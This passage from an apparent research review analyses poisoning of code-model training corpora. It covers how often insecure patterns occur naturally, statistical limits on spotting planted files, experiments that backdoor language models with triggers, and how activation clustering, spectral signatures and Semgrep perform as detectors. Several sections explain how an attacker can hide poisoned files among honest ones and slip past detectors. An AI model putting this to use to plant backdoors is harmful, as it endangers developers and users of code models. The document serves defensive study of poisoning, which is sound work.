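Studies of code committed to repositories give a better idea of what ends up in a corpus. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments such as "by ChatGPT". CodeQL flagged a weakness in 861 of the 7,117 files they analysed (12.1%). Among files from the two main tools, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, the share was 16% to 19% for Python and 3% to 7% for TypeScript.

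These rates are not comparable with the 0.11% base rate of `verify=False`, because they cover all 77 types of weakness that CodeQL found in the files, including failures to close a file or connection after use. They also do not show that AI is worse than people, since Schreiber and Tippe had no human-written files for comparison. A person may have written some of the flagged code, as the first weakness was typically 43 lines away from the comment that credited the AI.

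Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, avoided part of this problem by examining individual commits, which are saved sets of changes. They collected 302,600 commits signed by AI tools from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They excluded tests and ran static analysers on each file before and after the change to separate new problems from old ones. Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues found, 89.3% concerned style and maintainability, and the rest were security weaknesses or ordinary programming errors.

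One of their examples shows context-dependent insecurity. Copilot had written a Python command with the option `shell=True`, which can let attackers run their own commands if the program includes their text in the command. The analyser correctly flagged this pattern, and a programmer later removed it, but the command was fixed text that stopped a system service, so an attacker had nothing to change.

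Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still in the latest version of the repository. Even when an issue is fixed promptly, a corpus can keep the old version of the file. According to *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), the cleaned version of The Stack v2, a widely used corpus, still includes files affected by 6,947 publicly known vulnerabilities.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of AI and human code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They used comments to find 42,792 functions and other pieces of code that AI had probably written, along with 9,843 whole files. For comparison, they looked for code of about the same length, in the same language and from a nearby folder in the same repository. They took it from before the repository's first known use of AI, to be reasonably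 sure that a person had written it. Across more than 50 measures, AI and human code differed much less than laboratory studies had suggested. The differences in security depended on the programming language.

One weakness of this method is that the human code is always older than the AI code. A library may have adopted safer defaults in the meantime, which would bias the comparison in favour of the AI code. Mao and colleagues could also find only AI code that somebody had labelled, and programmers who add such labels may be more careful than those who don't. Even so, their comparison is much more informative than a count of alerts in AI code alone.

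Other evidence from repositories is fairly reassuring. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined changes proposed by AI agents that people accepted or rejected without discussion. Depending on the agent, 93% to 100% of these proposals left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) identified the commit just before each of more than 60 million bug fixes by people. Each of the three agents it examined had made that commit less often than its share of commits would predict. However, the fixes were for bugs of every kind, and the commit just before a fix did not necessarily cause the bug.

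AI-generated code seems prone to certain mistakes. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by AI agents. The same few weaknesses recurred in these, such as injection flaws and inefficient text-matching rules that an attacker can use to slow a program down. Along with Veracode's results, this suggests that AI may make some insecure patterns more common and others, such as broken cryptographic algorithms, less common.

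Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to measure whether AI writes mostly tests or mostly product code in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Their detector labelled 34% of core program files as AI-written, 22% of test files and 10% of configuration and data files.

The detector isn't accurate enough to support these figures. It was right 72% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, and its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled about 29% of the human-written files as AI. A detector with that false-positive rate would label a substantial share of code as AI-written even if people had written all of it. The differences between core code, tests and configuration may only reflect how often it mislabels each kind of file. Wang and colleagues also found that people introduced more than 75% of the sampled vulnerabilities,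 but that result depends on the same detector.

There is little sign so far that AI has greatly changed the share of public code that is insecure, although it is adding a lot of code. None of these studies measured how often AI-written files disable certificate verification or use ECB, so those rates may have changed undetected.

### From common to rare

The table below orders the patterns by conditional base rate, from about 70% down to 0.2%. Sorting by base rate would give a different order, since `verify=False` appears in more files than `send_file` does. Figures marked "about" are the rough estimates scaled up from part of Aghakhani and colleagues' sample, and they count calls instead of files. The ECB figure counts projects and excludes tests.

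| Pattern | Conditional base rate | Base rate per 100,000 files | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_file` in Flask | about 70% | about 82 | Aghakhani and colleagues |
| `verify=False` in `requests.get` | 11% | 109 | Yan and colleagues |
| `0.0.0.0` in a socket's `.bind()` | 6% | 6 | Yan and colleagues |
| Unsafe `yaml.load` | about 4% | about 14 | Aghakhani and colleagues |
| ECB mode | 3% of projects that use cryptography | – | Wickert and colleagues |
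| Direct call to Jinja2 | 1.8% | 2 | Yan and colleagues |
| Direct call to Jinja2 | about 0.2% | about 1 | Aghakhani and colleagues |

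## Why a poisoned file can look like an ordinary one

An attacker who plants `verify=False` in 140 files can hide them among hundreds of files in which honest programmers wrote the same setting. If she plants the direct call to Jinja2 instead, a corpus of more than 400,000 Python files may contain only ten honest examples. Whether planted files are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones depends partly on how many honest files contain the same code. It also depends on what the defender can tell from a file about its purpose, and on what else the defender can examine.

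### The argument

The argument that nobody can pick out the poison has four premises.

1. Programmers write the bait naturally more often than the attacker plants it.
2. The text of a file doesn't settle whether the bait in it is harmful, or whether somebody put it there on purpose.
3. The attacker can build her files from real ones.
4. The detector has only the files to go on.

A detector can't do much better than give every file that contains the bait the same probability of being poisoned, which is the attacker's share of those files.

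Premises 2 to 4 force the detector to guess, and premise 1 makes the guess a poor one. If the attacker had planted nine of every ten files that contain the bait, a detector that flagged every such file would still be guessing, but it would be right 90% of the time.

Researchers have done what premise 3 describes. For the simplest attack they tested, Aghakhani and colleagues collected real Flask files that build pages with the safe function `render_template`, and replaced that call with a direct call to Jinja2. Honest programmers had written everything else in those files, including the comments and variable names, so a detector that looks for clumsy or artificial code would find little.

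### A limit on every detector

Let *P* be the distribution of natural files that contain the bait, and *Q* the distribution of poisoned files. For any set of files, we can compare the probability that a file drawn from *P* belongs to the set with the probability that a file drawn from *Q* does. The total variation distance, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

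Whatever method a detector uses, it flags some set of files, *A*, and passes the rest. Its false-positive rate is *P*(*A*). Its miss rate, the share of poisoned files that it passes, is 1 − *Q*(*A*). Adding the two gives

false-positive rate + miss rate = 1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)) ≥ 1 − TV(*P*, *Q*),

because the difference *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) can't exceed the total variation distance.

If *P* and *Q* are identical, the two error rates add up to 100% for every detector. Flagging every file misses no poison but has a false-positive rate of 100%. Tossing a coin for each file makes both error rates 50%. More computing power or a better model won't lower the sum.

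Suppose instead that 40% of natural files with `verify=False` are in test folders, while the attacker puts none of hers there because she wants the model to suggest the setting in products. If the files are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.4. A detector that flags every file outside test folders then misses no poison and has a false-positive rate of 60%, so its error rates add up to 60%, the lowest sum any detector can achieve.

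*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for the average of the two error rates. A detector that knows both distributions can reach this bound by flagging whatever is more probable under *Q* than under *P*.

A real defender's task is harder because she doesn't know *Q*, which depends on the attack. Pichler and colleagues also proved that if the data can take infinitely many values, every detector designed without knowledge of the attack does no better than chance in some cases, even when clean and poisoned data barely overlap. In their toy example, the attacker knew which summary of the data the detector would test, and altered the data without changing how that summary was distributed. This let the attacker replace about half of 150 data points without the test detecting anything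 unusual.

That worst-case result rules out a detector that works against every attack, but Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that a detector built for a particular kind of attack may still work well.

It also matters that *P* covers only files that contain the bait, because a false-positive rate measured over all clean files can make a poor detector look good. In the sample of 432,243 Python files that Yan and colleagues used for their counts, a plain search for `verify=False` would find all 140 planted files. It would also wrongly flag 471 clean files, which is more than three times the number planted, even though it is only 0.11% of the clean files.

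### How likely is a flagged file to be poisoned?

Suppose a corpus contains *m* planted files and *k* natural files with the bait. If *P* and *Q* are identical, a detector that flags a share *s* of the natural files will, on average, flag the same share of the planted ones. Its precision is then about

*sm* / (*sm* + *sk*) = *m* / (*m* + *k*).

The share *s* cancels out, so making the detector stricter or more lenient doesn't help.

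Yan and colleagues planted 140 files containing the bait in each attack. The table shows what share of all files containing the bait those 140 would make up in their sample, and in larger corpora where the same proportion of files contain it naturally.

| Corpus | Natural `verify=False` | Share planted | Natural direct calls to Jinja2 | Share planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 432,243 files | 471 | 23% | 10 | 93% |
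| Ten times larger | 4,710 | 3% | 100 | 58% |
| A hundred times larger | 47,100 | 0.3% | 1,000 | 12% |

In the original sample, a defender who deletes every file with the direct call to Jinja2 removes all the poison and loses ten unpoisoned files. Removing the `verify=False` poison the same way from a corpus ten times larger would mean deleting 4,710 unpoisoned files.

Yan and colleagues used a smaller training set than any of these, with about 80,000 files at a time. A set of that size would contain roughly 87 natural cases of `verify=False`. About 62% of the files with the setting would then be planted, so premise 1 would be false even for this common bait.

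The formula assumes that *P* and *Q* are identical, but it's easy to extend. If a file has some feature *x*, such as a particular import, the odds that it is poisoned are

(*m*/*k*) × (*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)).

A file with the feature is as likely to be poisoned as natural only if the feature is *k*/*m* times as common among poisoned files as among natural ones. For `verify=False`, that is about 3.4 times in the original sample and 34 times in the corpus ten times larger. So in a large corpus, poisoned files can differ noticeably from natural ones while most files with the feature are still natural.

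### Does a larger corpus need more poison?

The table keeps the number of planted files at 140 while the corpus grows. This is fair only if an attacker doesn't need more files to poison a model trained on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text of models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

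The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. When the poisoned share of the training data falls 10,000-fold, the trigger has to become 100 times stronger to compensate if the neuron can't learn new features, but only ten times stronger if it can, because the neuron then develops its own detector for the trigger. A large language model is far more complicated, so this result suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove it.

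Partial filtering is also much less useful when an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. If 250 are enough and the attacker plants 1,000, a filter that removes three quarters of them still leaves 250.

However, a model can easily learn to produce gibberish after a special phrase, and ordinary documents will hardly ever contradict it. At least when the attacker uses no special trigger, thousands of files contradict `verify=False` by calling `requests.get` with the certificate check on. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors, and they didn't test whether the effects survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

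Later studies suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to make it secretly send a user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it commonly worked with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the clean data only varied fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weak test of what happens in a corpus thousands of times larger.

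Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that had to survive several later rounds of clean training. The trigger was meant to make the model issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They planted 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The model issued the command for only 1.4% of the prompts with the trigger, although it had 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many documents, it did so for 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the main experiments, the attack worked better on larger models.

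Adding clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tried to make a model answer in German whenever the user was called Michael. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never did this. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the attack worked best when 30% were poisoned, producing German answers to 58.7% of the relevant prompts, and failed completely when all were poisoned. The clean examples had other names or no name, which may have helped the model learn that the name mattered. Fine-tuning on a large share of poisoned data is quite unlike planting a few files in a public corpus, but the result still counts against relying on dilution as a defence.

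None of these experiments measured suggestions of insecure code. Hu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether an attacker can plant subtle vulnerabilities as durably as a fixed command. There is good evidence that the required number of files doesn't grow in proportion to the corpus, but it isn't known whether 140 files would be enough in a corpus of 43 million. The lower rows of the table therefore show only how well the poison would be hidden.

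### Noticing an excess

A defender may be able to tell that her corpus has been poisoned without being able to find the poisoned files. Suppose she knows from trusted code that 11.4% of the files that call `requests.get` also turn off the certificate check. Among 4,124 such files, she expects 471 cases. If the files were independent, the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) would be √(*np*(1 − *p*)), or about 20, where *n* is the number of files and *p* is the natural rate. If she found 611 cases, the extra 140 would put the count 6.9 standard deviations above the expected number, which would almost never happen by chance. Yet any one of those 611 files would have only a 23% probability of being planted.

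| Corpus | Expected `verify=False` | Standard deviation | 140 extra cases, in standard deviations | The same for direct calls to Jinja2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 432,243 files | 471 | 20 | 6.9 | 45 |
| Ten times larger | 4,710 | 65 | 2.2 | 14 |
| A hundred times larger | 47,100 | 204 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

The expected number of cases grows in proportion to the size of the corpus, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that size. The excess from planted files can therefore remain noticeable in a corpus where the individual files are hard to find. In the largest corpus, direct calls to Jinja2 exceed the expected number by 4.5 standard deviations, although only 12% of the files with the call are planted.

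These figures are optimistic for the defender because she needs to know the natural rate very accurately. In the corpus ten times larger, 140 files are only a third of one percent of the files that call `requests.get`. The rates in the two parts of Yan and colleagues' sample differed by 0.8 percentage points, so a defender who took her expected rate from a sample of that size couldn't detect such a small excess.

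Programmers also tend to repeat the setting within a project, so files aren't independent and the total varies more than the simple formula implies. If each repository has *g* relevant files and the correlation between files in the same repository is *ρ*, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*). With invented values of ten files per repository and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The excess then falls from 6.9 to 3.6 standard deviations in the original sample, and from 2.2 to 1.1 in the corpus ten times larger. A single large project that turns off the check in 140 files would produce the same excess as the attacker.

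Small differences between natural and poisoned files can add up across a dataset. Pichler and colleagues' lower bound on the average error for a whole dataset is ½ − ½*m*TV(*P*, *Q*), where *m* is the expected number of planted files. If the total variation distance is only 0.01, the false-positive and false-negative rates for single files add up to at least 99%, which is hardly better than chance. But with 140 planted files, the dataset bound is below zero, so it doesn't rule out a reliable test for whether the corpus contains poison. A positive result would justify a closer look at where the files came from, but wouldn't tell the defender which ones to delete.

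### Rare baits

Premise 1 is false for many baits that researchers have used, such as the direct call to Jinja2. It is probably also false for ECB mode in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, since only about 56 of their training repositories selected an AES mode at all. Even if 50 natural files had used ECB, the 800 planted files would have made up 94% of all files using it.

This doesn't help a defender who doesn't know what the bait is, but she can list the insecure patterns her static analyser recognises and look at the rare ones first. If she deletes every file with a rare pattern, she loses few files, whether or not anyone planted them. An attacker who expects this will choose a common pattern, or disguise a rare one so that the analyser doesn't recognise it.

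### Clues to what a file is for

A path such as `tests/test_client.py` or an import of the testing tool `pytest` usually identifies a file as a test, so Premise 2 is too strong if it means that a file reveals nothing about its purpose. But the attacker has a reason to avoid these signs, because she wants the model to suggest her bait in products.

A defender can therefore exclude the files that are obviously tests. If 40% of the 471 natural files were tests, about 283 would remain alongside the 140 planted files, and the planted share would rise from 23% to 33%. In the corpus ten times larger, it would rise from 3% to about 5%. This helps, but the defender still has a long list of natural files to review, because many honest programmers also turn off the check in product code.

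The way attackers build poisoned files may leave subtler clues. When a program connects with verification off, the `requests` library issues a warning, and some programmers add a line to silence it. A file made by changing one setting in a secure client wouldn't have that line. It also might lack the private address or the comment about a self-signed certificate that explains the setting in an ordinary file. *Q* may therefore be closer to the distribution of secure files with one setting changed than to *P*. The attacker could fix this by starting from files in which somebody had already turned verification off, or by adding the details that usually accompany that setting. But she has to think of doing so, and she can't be sure which details the defender will compare.

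### The link between trigger and bait

To teach the model to connect a trigger with the bait, an attacker must make the two appear together in the planted files more often than they otherwise would. A defender can look for such connections. Suppose 50 of the 4,124 files that call `requests.get` are payment clients, and six of these turn off the certificate check with `verify=False`, which is roughly the usual rate. The attacker adds 140 payment clients, all with that setting. The share of payment clients with the setting rises from 12% to 77%, and 96% of the payment clients that have it are planted. Across all the files with the setting, only 23% are planted, so a narrow trigger makes the poison far easier to find for a defender who knows which kind of file to check.

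The defender doesn't know the trigger, though, and has to check a huge number of possible ones. She will also find contexts that correlate with insecure code for innocent reasons. If a brand of security camera ships with self-signed certificates, nearly every file that imports the camera's library may turn off certificate verification. Counting alone can't distinguish that pattern from an attack on the library's users. Triggerless poisoning avoids creating a telltale correlation by spreading the insecure examples across all kinds of files, but those examples then have to compete with all the secure code in the same contexts.

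The attacks tested by Schuster and colleagues could leave other traces. For most attacks, they inserted a line with the bait at a random place in each of 800 random files from popular repositories. An encryption call could therefore appear in the middle of unrelated code, with variables that the file never defined. To teach the model when not to suggest the bait, the researchers often made one or two more copies of each file with a secure choice or an unrelated call in the same place, which brought the poison to as many as 2,400 files. In one version of the attack, the line that identified the target appeared exactly 11 times in each file with the bait.

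Schuster and colleagues discuss what a defender might notice and how an attacker could respond.

| What might give the poison away | The attacker's response |
|---|---|
| At least 800 files and about 180,000 lines of code in one repository, a size that only 1.5% of repositories exceed | Spread the files over several repositories, or cut each file off after the bait |
| Up to three nearly identical copies of each file | Use different base files for each kind of example |
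| The same line repeated exactly 11 times | Vary the number |

They add that a defender can't simply exclude big repositories, because those with more than 180,000 lines supplied about 42% of the code in their training corpus. Measuring overall similarity didn't reveal the attack either. When they compared poisoned files with the targeted repository's code, a similarity checker matched 42 lines on average, compared with 46 for randomly chosen files.

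These responses are convincing for the copies and repeated lines, which an attacker can easily avoid, but they don't address the random placement. To make an encryption call fit its surroundings, the attacker needs files that already encrypt something, and the roughly 56 repositories that selected an AES mode may not have contained 800 different such files. A rare function therefore gives her few natural cases to hide among and few realistic files to build from. She can look in less popular repositories or have a language model write new files, but premise 3 is then less well supported.

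Yan and colleagues found 535 files with `render_template` that they could poison, but used only 20 and made seven poisoned copies of each to match the design of an earlier attack. A developer who removes near-duplicates would probably have deleted many of these copies. Yan and colleagues note that their attack doesn't need the copies, so an attacker could have used 140 different files.

### Backdoors as ordinary features

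Image researchers have had the same difficulty separating planted connections from natural ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered collection was more likely to classify other pictures as cats if they contained a hat. An unpoisoned collection might also contain many cats in hats. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts of many known backdoors in models trained on unpoisoned data.

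Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature unless we make assumptions about the data or the attack. They show that existing defences all make such assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal representation of the data, and others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. An attacker who knows the assumption can design an attack that violates it.

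Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. The defence also assumes that a simple sum of the training examples' separate effects can predict this output. To check both assumptions, for each of eight attacks they trained 100,000 models on random parts of a set of small images.

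The assumption about strength held in seven cases. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and the model had learned the trigger so well that one more example made no difference. Training on smaller parts of the data solved this.

This method would be very hard to apply to a code corpus, since training even one large model is expensive. It also wouldn't reveal intent, because a strong connection between payment clients and `verify=False` looks the same whether an attacker planted it or a careless payment company published hundreds of sample programs. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to remove the planted one first. The same reasoning applies to code, because a model that has learned to leave payment clients unprotected is dangerous to its users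 whether or not anyone planted the connection.

### Evidence outside the file

Many developers make the choice described in Premise 4, but they could choose differently. Anyone who downloads a repository can usually also see who owns it, when the owner's account was created, and how the files changed over time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of planted files came from accounts less than a year old, compared with 2% of natural files that contain the bait. New accounts would then be 35 times as common among the planted files. In the corpus ten times larger, a file with `verify=False` from a new account would have a 51% probability of being poisoned, up from 3%. The total variation bound still applies, but to the joint distributions of file and history, which can be much further apart than the distributions of text alone.

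Hu and colleagues likewise argue that developers should treat the origin of training data as part of a model's security. A file's origin can't prove that it is safe, because an attacker can open accounts years in advance or take over an established project. But either takes more time and effort than changing a line of code, and the attacker has to do it before knowing which signs of age or reputation the defender will check.

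## How well detectors have separated poisoned code from clean code

The overlap between natural and poisoned files limits how well any detector can do, but real detectors may fall well short of that limit. A static analyser examines only the text of a file. Two other well-known detectors examine how a trained model responds to the file, since training may reveal a difference that is hard to find in the text. Both worked very well on images but much worse on code.

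### Reading a model's internal representations

A model processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that it passes to the next. Researchers call this list an internal representation and treat it as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Inputs that the model handles similarly end up close together in that space.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a model can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained model will call both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit", but in the latter case because of the sticker. Activation clustering looks for this difference in five steps:

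1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the representation in the last layer before the output.
3. Group the examples by label and compress each representation to about ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters, so that every point belongs to the cluster with the nearer centre.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because the algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data. In the original experiments, clean groups tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned groups usually split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new model without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify the examples left out. If it classifies most of the examples labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, their labels were probably false.

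When a tenth of the images in a set of handwritten digits were poisoned, the method separated them from the clean ones with almost 100% accuracy. Clustering the raw images was only 59% accurate, so training had made the poisoned images easier to distinguish.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from the representations of all examples with the same label, but look for outliers instead of clusters. They compute the average representation, subtract it from each one, and find the direction *v* in which the results vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score,

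*s_i* = ((*r_i* − *r̄*) · *v*)²,

where *r_i* is its representation and *r̄* is the average. The score is high for examples that lie far from the average in that direction. The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned examples there could be, removes one and a half times that many from the top of the list, and trains the model again.

This works if the poison is what makes the representations vary most. Suppose a share *ε* of the examples is poisoned, the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance *d* apart, and neither group has a standard deviation above *σ* in any direction. The gap between the groups adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² to the variance along the line that joins their averages. If the poison is rare, this addition is tiny, and *v* will probably reflect something else, such as the difference between long and short files. Tran, Li and Mądry proved that the method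 can separate the groups if

*d*² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*.

By this formula, the method is guaranteed to work with a gap of about 8 standard deviations when 10% of the examples are poisoned, 24 when 1% are, and 77 when 0.1% are. It may also work with smaller gaps, and the researchers did not try to find the best constant. But the gap needed for this guarantee grows as poisoned examples get rarer, which is a problem for anyone looking for a few hundred poisoned files among millions.

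In image experiments, 250 altered pictures in a class of 5,000 were enough to plant a backdoor, and the detection method often removed all of the altered ones.

Those pictures had a visible mark and a false label, while a triggerless file with `verify=False` has neither. Honest programmers write the same line in similar files, so the model can learn the line in the same way from planted and honest files, and there is no obvious reason why it would represent the planted ones differently.

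### An early test on code

Schuster and colleagues tested both detectors on their poisoned code models. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by letting the detectors use files from the attacker's own poisoning set as examples of what to look for. The table shows the false-positive rate (FPR) and recall for two models, Pythia and GPT-2. A targeted attack affects suggestions only for a chosen repository or developer.

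| Model and attack | Bait | Clustering: FPR | Clustering: recall | Spectral: FPR | Spectral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untargeted | ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, untargeted | SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-2, targeted | ECB | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, targeted | SSLv3 | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Pythia, untargeted | ECB | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
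| Pythia, untargeted | SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Pythia, targeted | ECB | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Pythia, targeted | SSLv3 | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

A detector that flags files at random flags the same share of poisoned files as of clean ones. Spectral signatures did worse than that in six of the eight tests, though sometimes only slightly. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, for example, they flagged 89.8% of the clean files but only 82.7% of the poisoned ones. Clustering always did better than chance, but it would have removed at least a third of the clean files.

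The exception is the SSLv3 attack on Pythia, where spectral signatures caught nearly all the poisoned code. Poisoned code can therefore leave a clear trace in a model's representations, but a defender couldn't count on finding one, because the same bait left no trace in GPT-2 that this method could use.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because both models are tiny by current standards and the randomly placed baits should have been easier to detect than ones placed by a careful attacker.

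### Poison without a trigger

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested the case most relevant here, poisoning without a trigger. Her training data consisted of short Python programs, each paired with an English description. To poison a pair, she kept the description and replaced the secure program with an insecure one that did the same job. She also removed comments and wording that would have revealed the weakness.

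She trained three small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on 1,200 of these pairs. In successive runs she raised the number of poisoned pairs from 0 to 240 (20%) in steps of 60. She then tried to find them with spectral signatures, activation clustering and the static analyser Semgrep, and scored each detector by F1 (precision and recall combined), where 1 is perfect.

The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, with CodeT5+ at 20% poisoning. Flagging all 1,200 samples would have scored 0.33, with 100% recall and 20% precision.

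At lower poisoning rates, the method compares slightly better with random selection. It flagged 10% of the samples on clean data. With 60 samples poisoned, a random 10% of the dataset would on average include six of them, a precision of 5%. The method matched those figures exactly with CodeBERT. With CodeT5+, it caught 28% of the poisoned samples with a precision of 14%, so this model's representations contained some information about which samples were poisoned, but far too little to clean a dataset.

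The way Improta applied the method may explain part of this failure. She took the representations from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English description, and the attack had left the descriptions unchanged. The encoder could therefore respond differently to a poisoned pair only if training had linked the pair's description to the insecure program. A detector that also reads the program would have more information, although Schuster and colleagues' detectors had the code and mostly failed too.

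Activation clustering reached 0.40 at best, with AST-T5 at 20% poisoning. Improta tried four versions, combining two ways of compressing the representations with two clustering algorithms, and none did consistently well. The results on unpoisoned data are more worrying, because with CodeT5+ one version flagged 61% of the clean samples as poisoned while another flagged 1%. A defender who doesn't know whether her data is poisoned has no obvious way to choose between the versions.

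Semgrep, which needs no model, did best.

| Poisoned samples | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 91 of 1,200 | – | – | – |
| 60 | 35 | 80 of 1,140 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 120 | 73 | 62 of 1,080 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 240 | 149 | 38 of 960 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Semgrep's precision rises with the share of poisoned code, mainly because there is more of it to find. Its recall hardly changes. A detector with 60% recall and a fixed false-positive rate of 7.6%, Semgrep's rate on the clean set, would have a precision of 29% at 5% poisoning and 66% at 20%.

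The rest of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Between the first row and the last, Improta replaced 240 secure programs with insecure ones, and Semgrep's false alarms fell from 91 to 38. If its results for the other 960 secure programs stayed the same, it must have flagged 53 of the 240 removed programs, or 22%. It flagged only 4% of the 960 that remained.

The totals suggest that false alarms are concentrated in security-related code, where a secure program may use the same functions as an insecure one. This is an inference, since Improta doesn't list the programs that Semgrep flagged. An attacker's files belong to the same part of the corpus, where the overall false-positive rate is too low an estimate.

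The study has several limits. The largest model whose size Improta gives has 226 million parameters, and CodeBERT wrote such poor code that its representations may have been of little use for any purpose. The set of 1,200 samples is also very small. Improta checked the pairs by hand, which makes the labels trustworthy, but every poisoned program therefore had a real weakness and every clean program was meant to be secure. In a public corpus, many clean files contain the same weaknesses as the poison, so Semgrep would probably have more trouble there. She also doesn't report how often the trained models produced insecure code, which matters because a detector that reads representations can only find what the model has learned.

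The failure of the two representation-based methods is therefore a good reason not to use them as they are, but it is weak evidence about whether a large modern model's representations could help detect poisoned code.

### The base-rate fallacy

Improta's lowest poisoning rate, 5%, is far above what a defender should expect in a public corpus. If one file in 1,000 were poisoned in a corpus of a million files, and Semgrep still had a recall of about 60% and a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it would flag about 600 of the 1,000 poisoned files and about 75,900 clean ones. Its precision would be below 0.8%, so a reviewer would have to open about 127 flagged files to find one that is poisoned.

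Many people would guess a much higher figure, because a detector that is right about more than 92% of clean files sounds reliable. They would be committing the base-rate fallacy, which means judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare its target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the idea to programs that watch a computer system for break-ins. Nearly all activity on such a system is innocent, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Under assumptions Axelsson considered reasonable, the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness.

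False positives also limit precision here more than missed files do. If Semgrep caught every poisoned file instead of 60%, its precision would rise only from 0.8% to 1.3%. To make half of its alarms correct without improving its recall, its developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of what Improta measured.

The next table applies the same formula to Semgrep and to the best results Schuster and colleagues obtained for the other two detectors.

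| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 5% poisoned | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, best case | 100% | 33.6% | 14% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Spectral signatures, best case | 100% | 17.8% | 23% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Semgrep | 60% | 7.6% | 29% | 7.4% | 0.8% |

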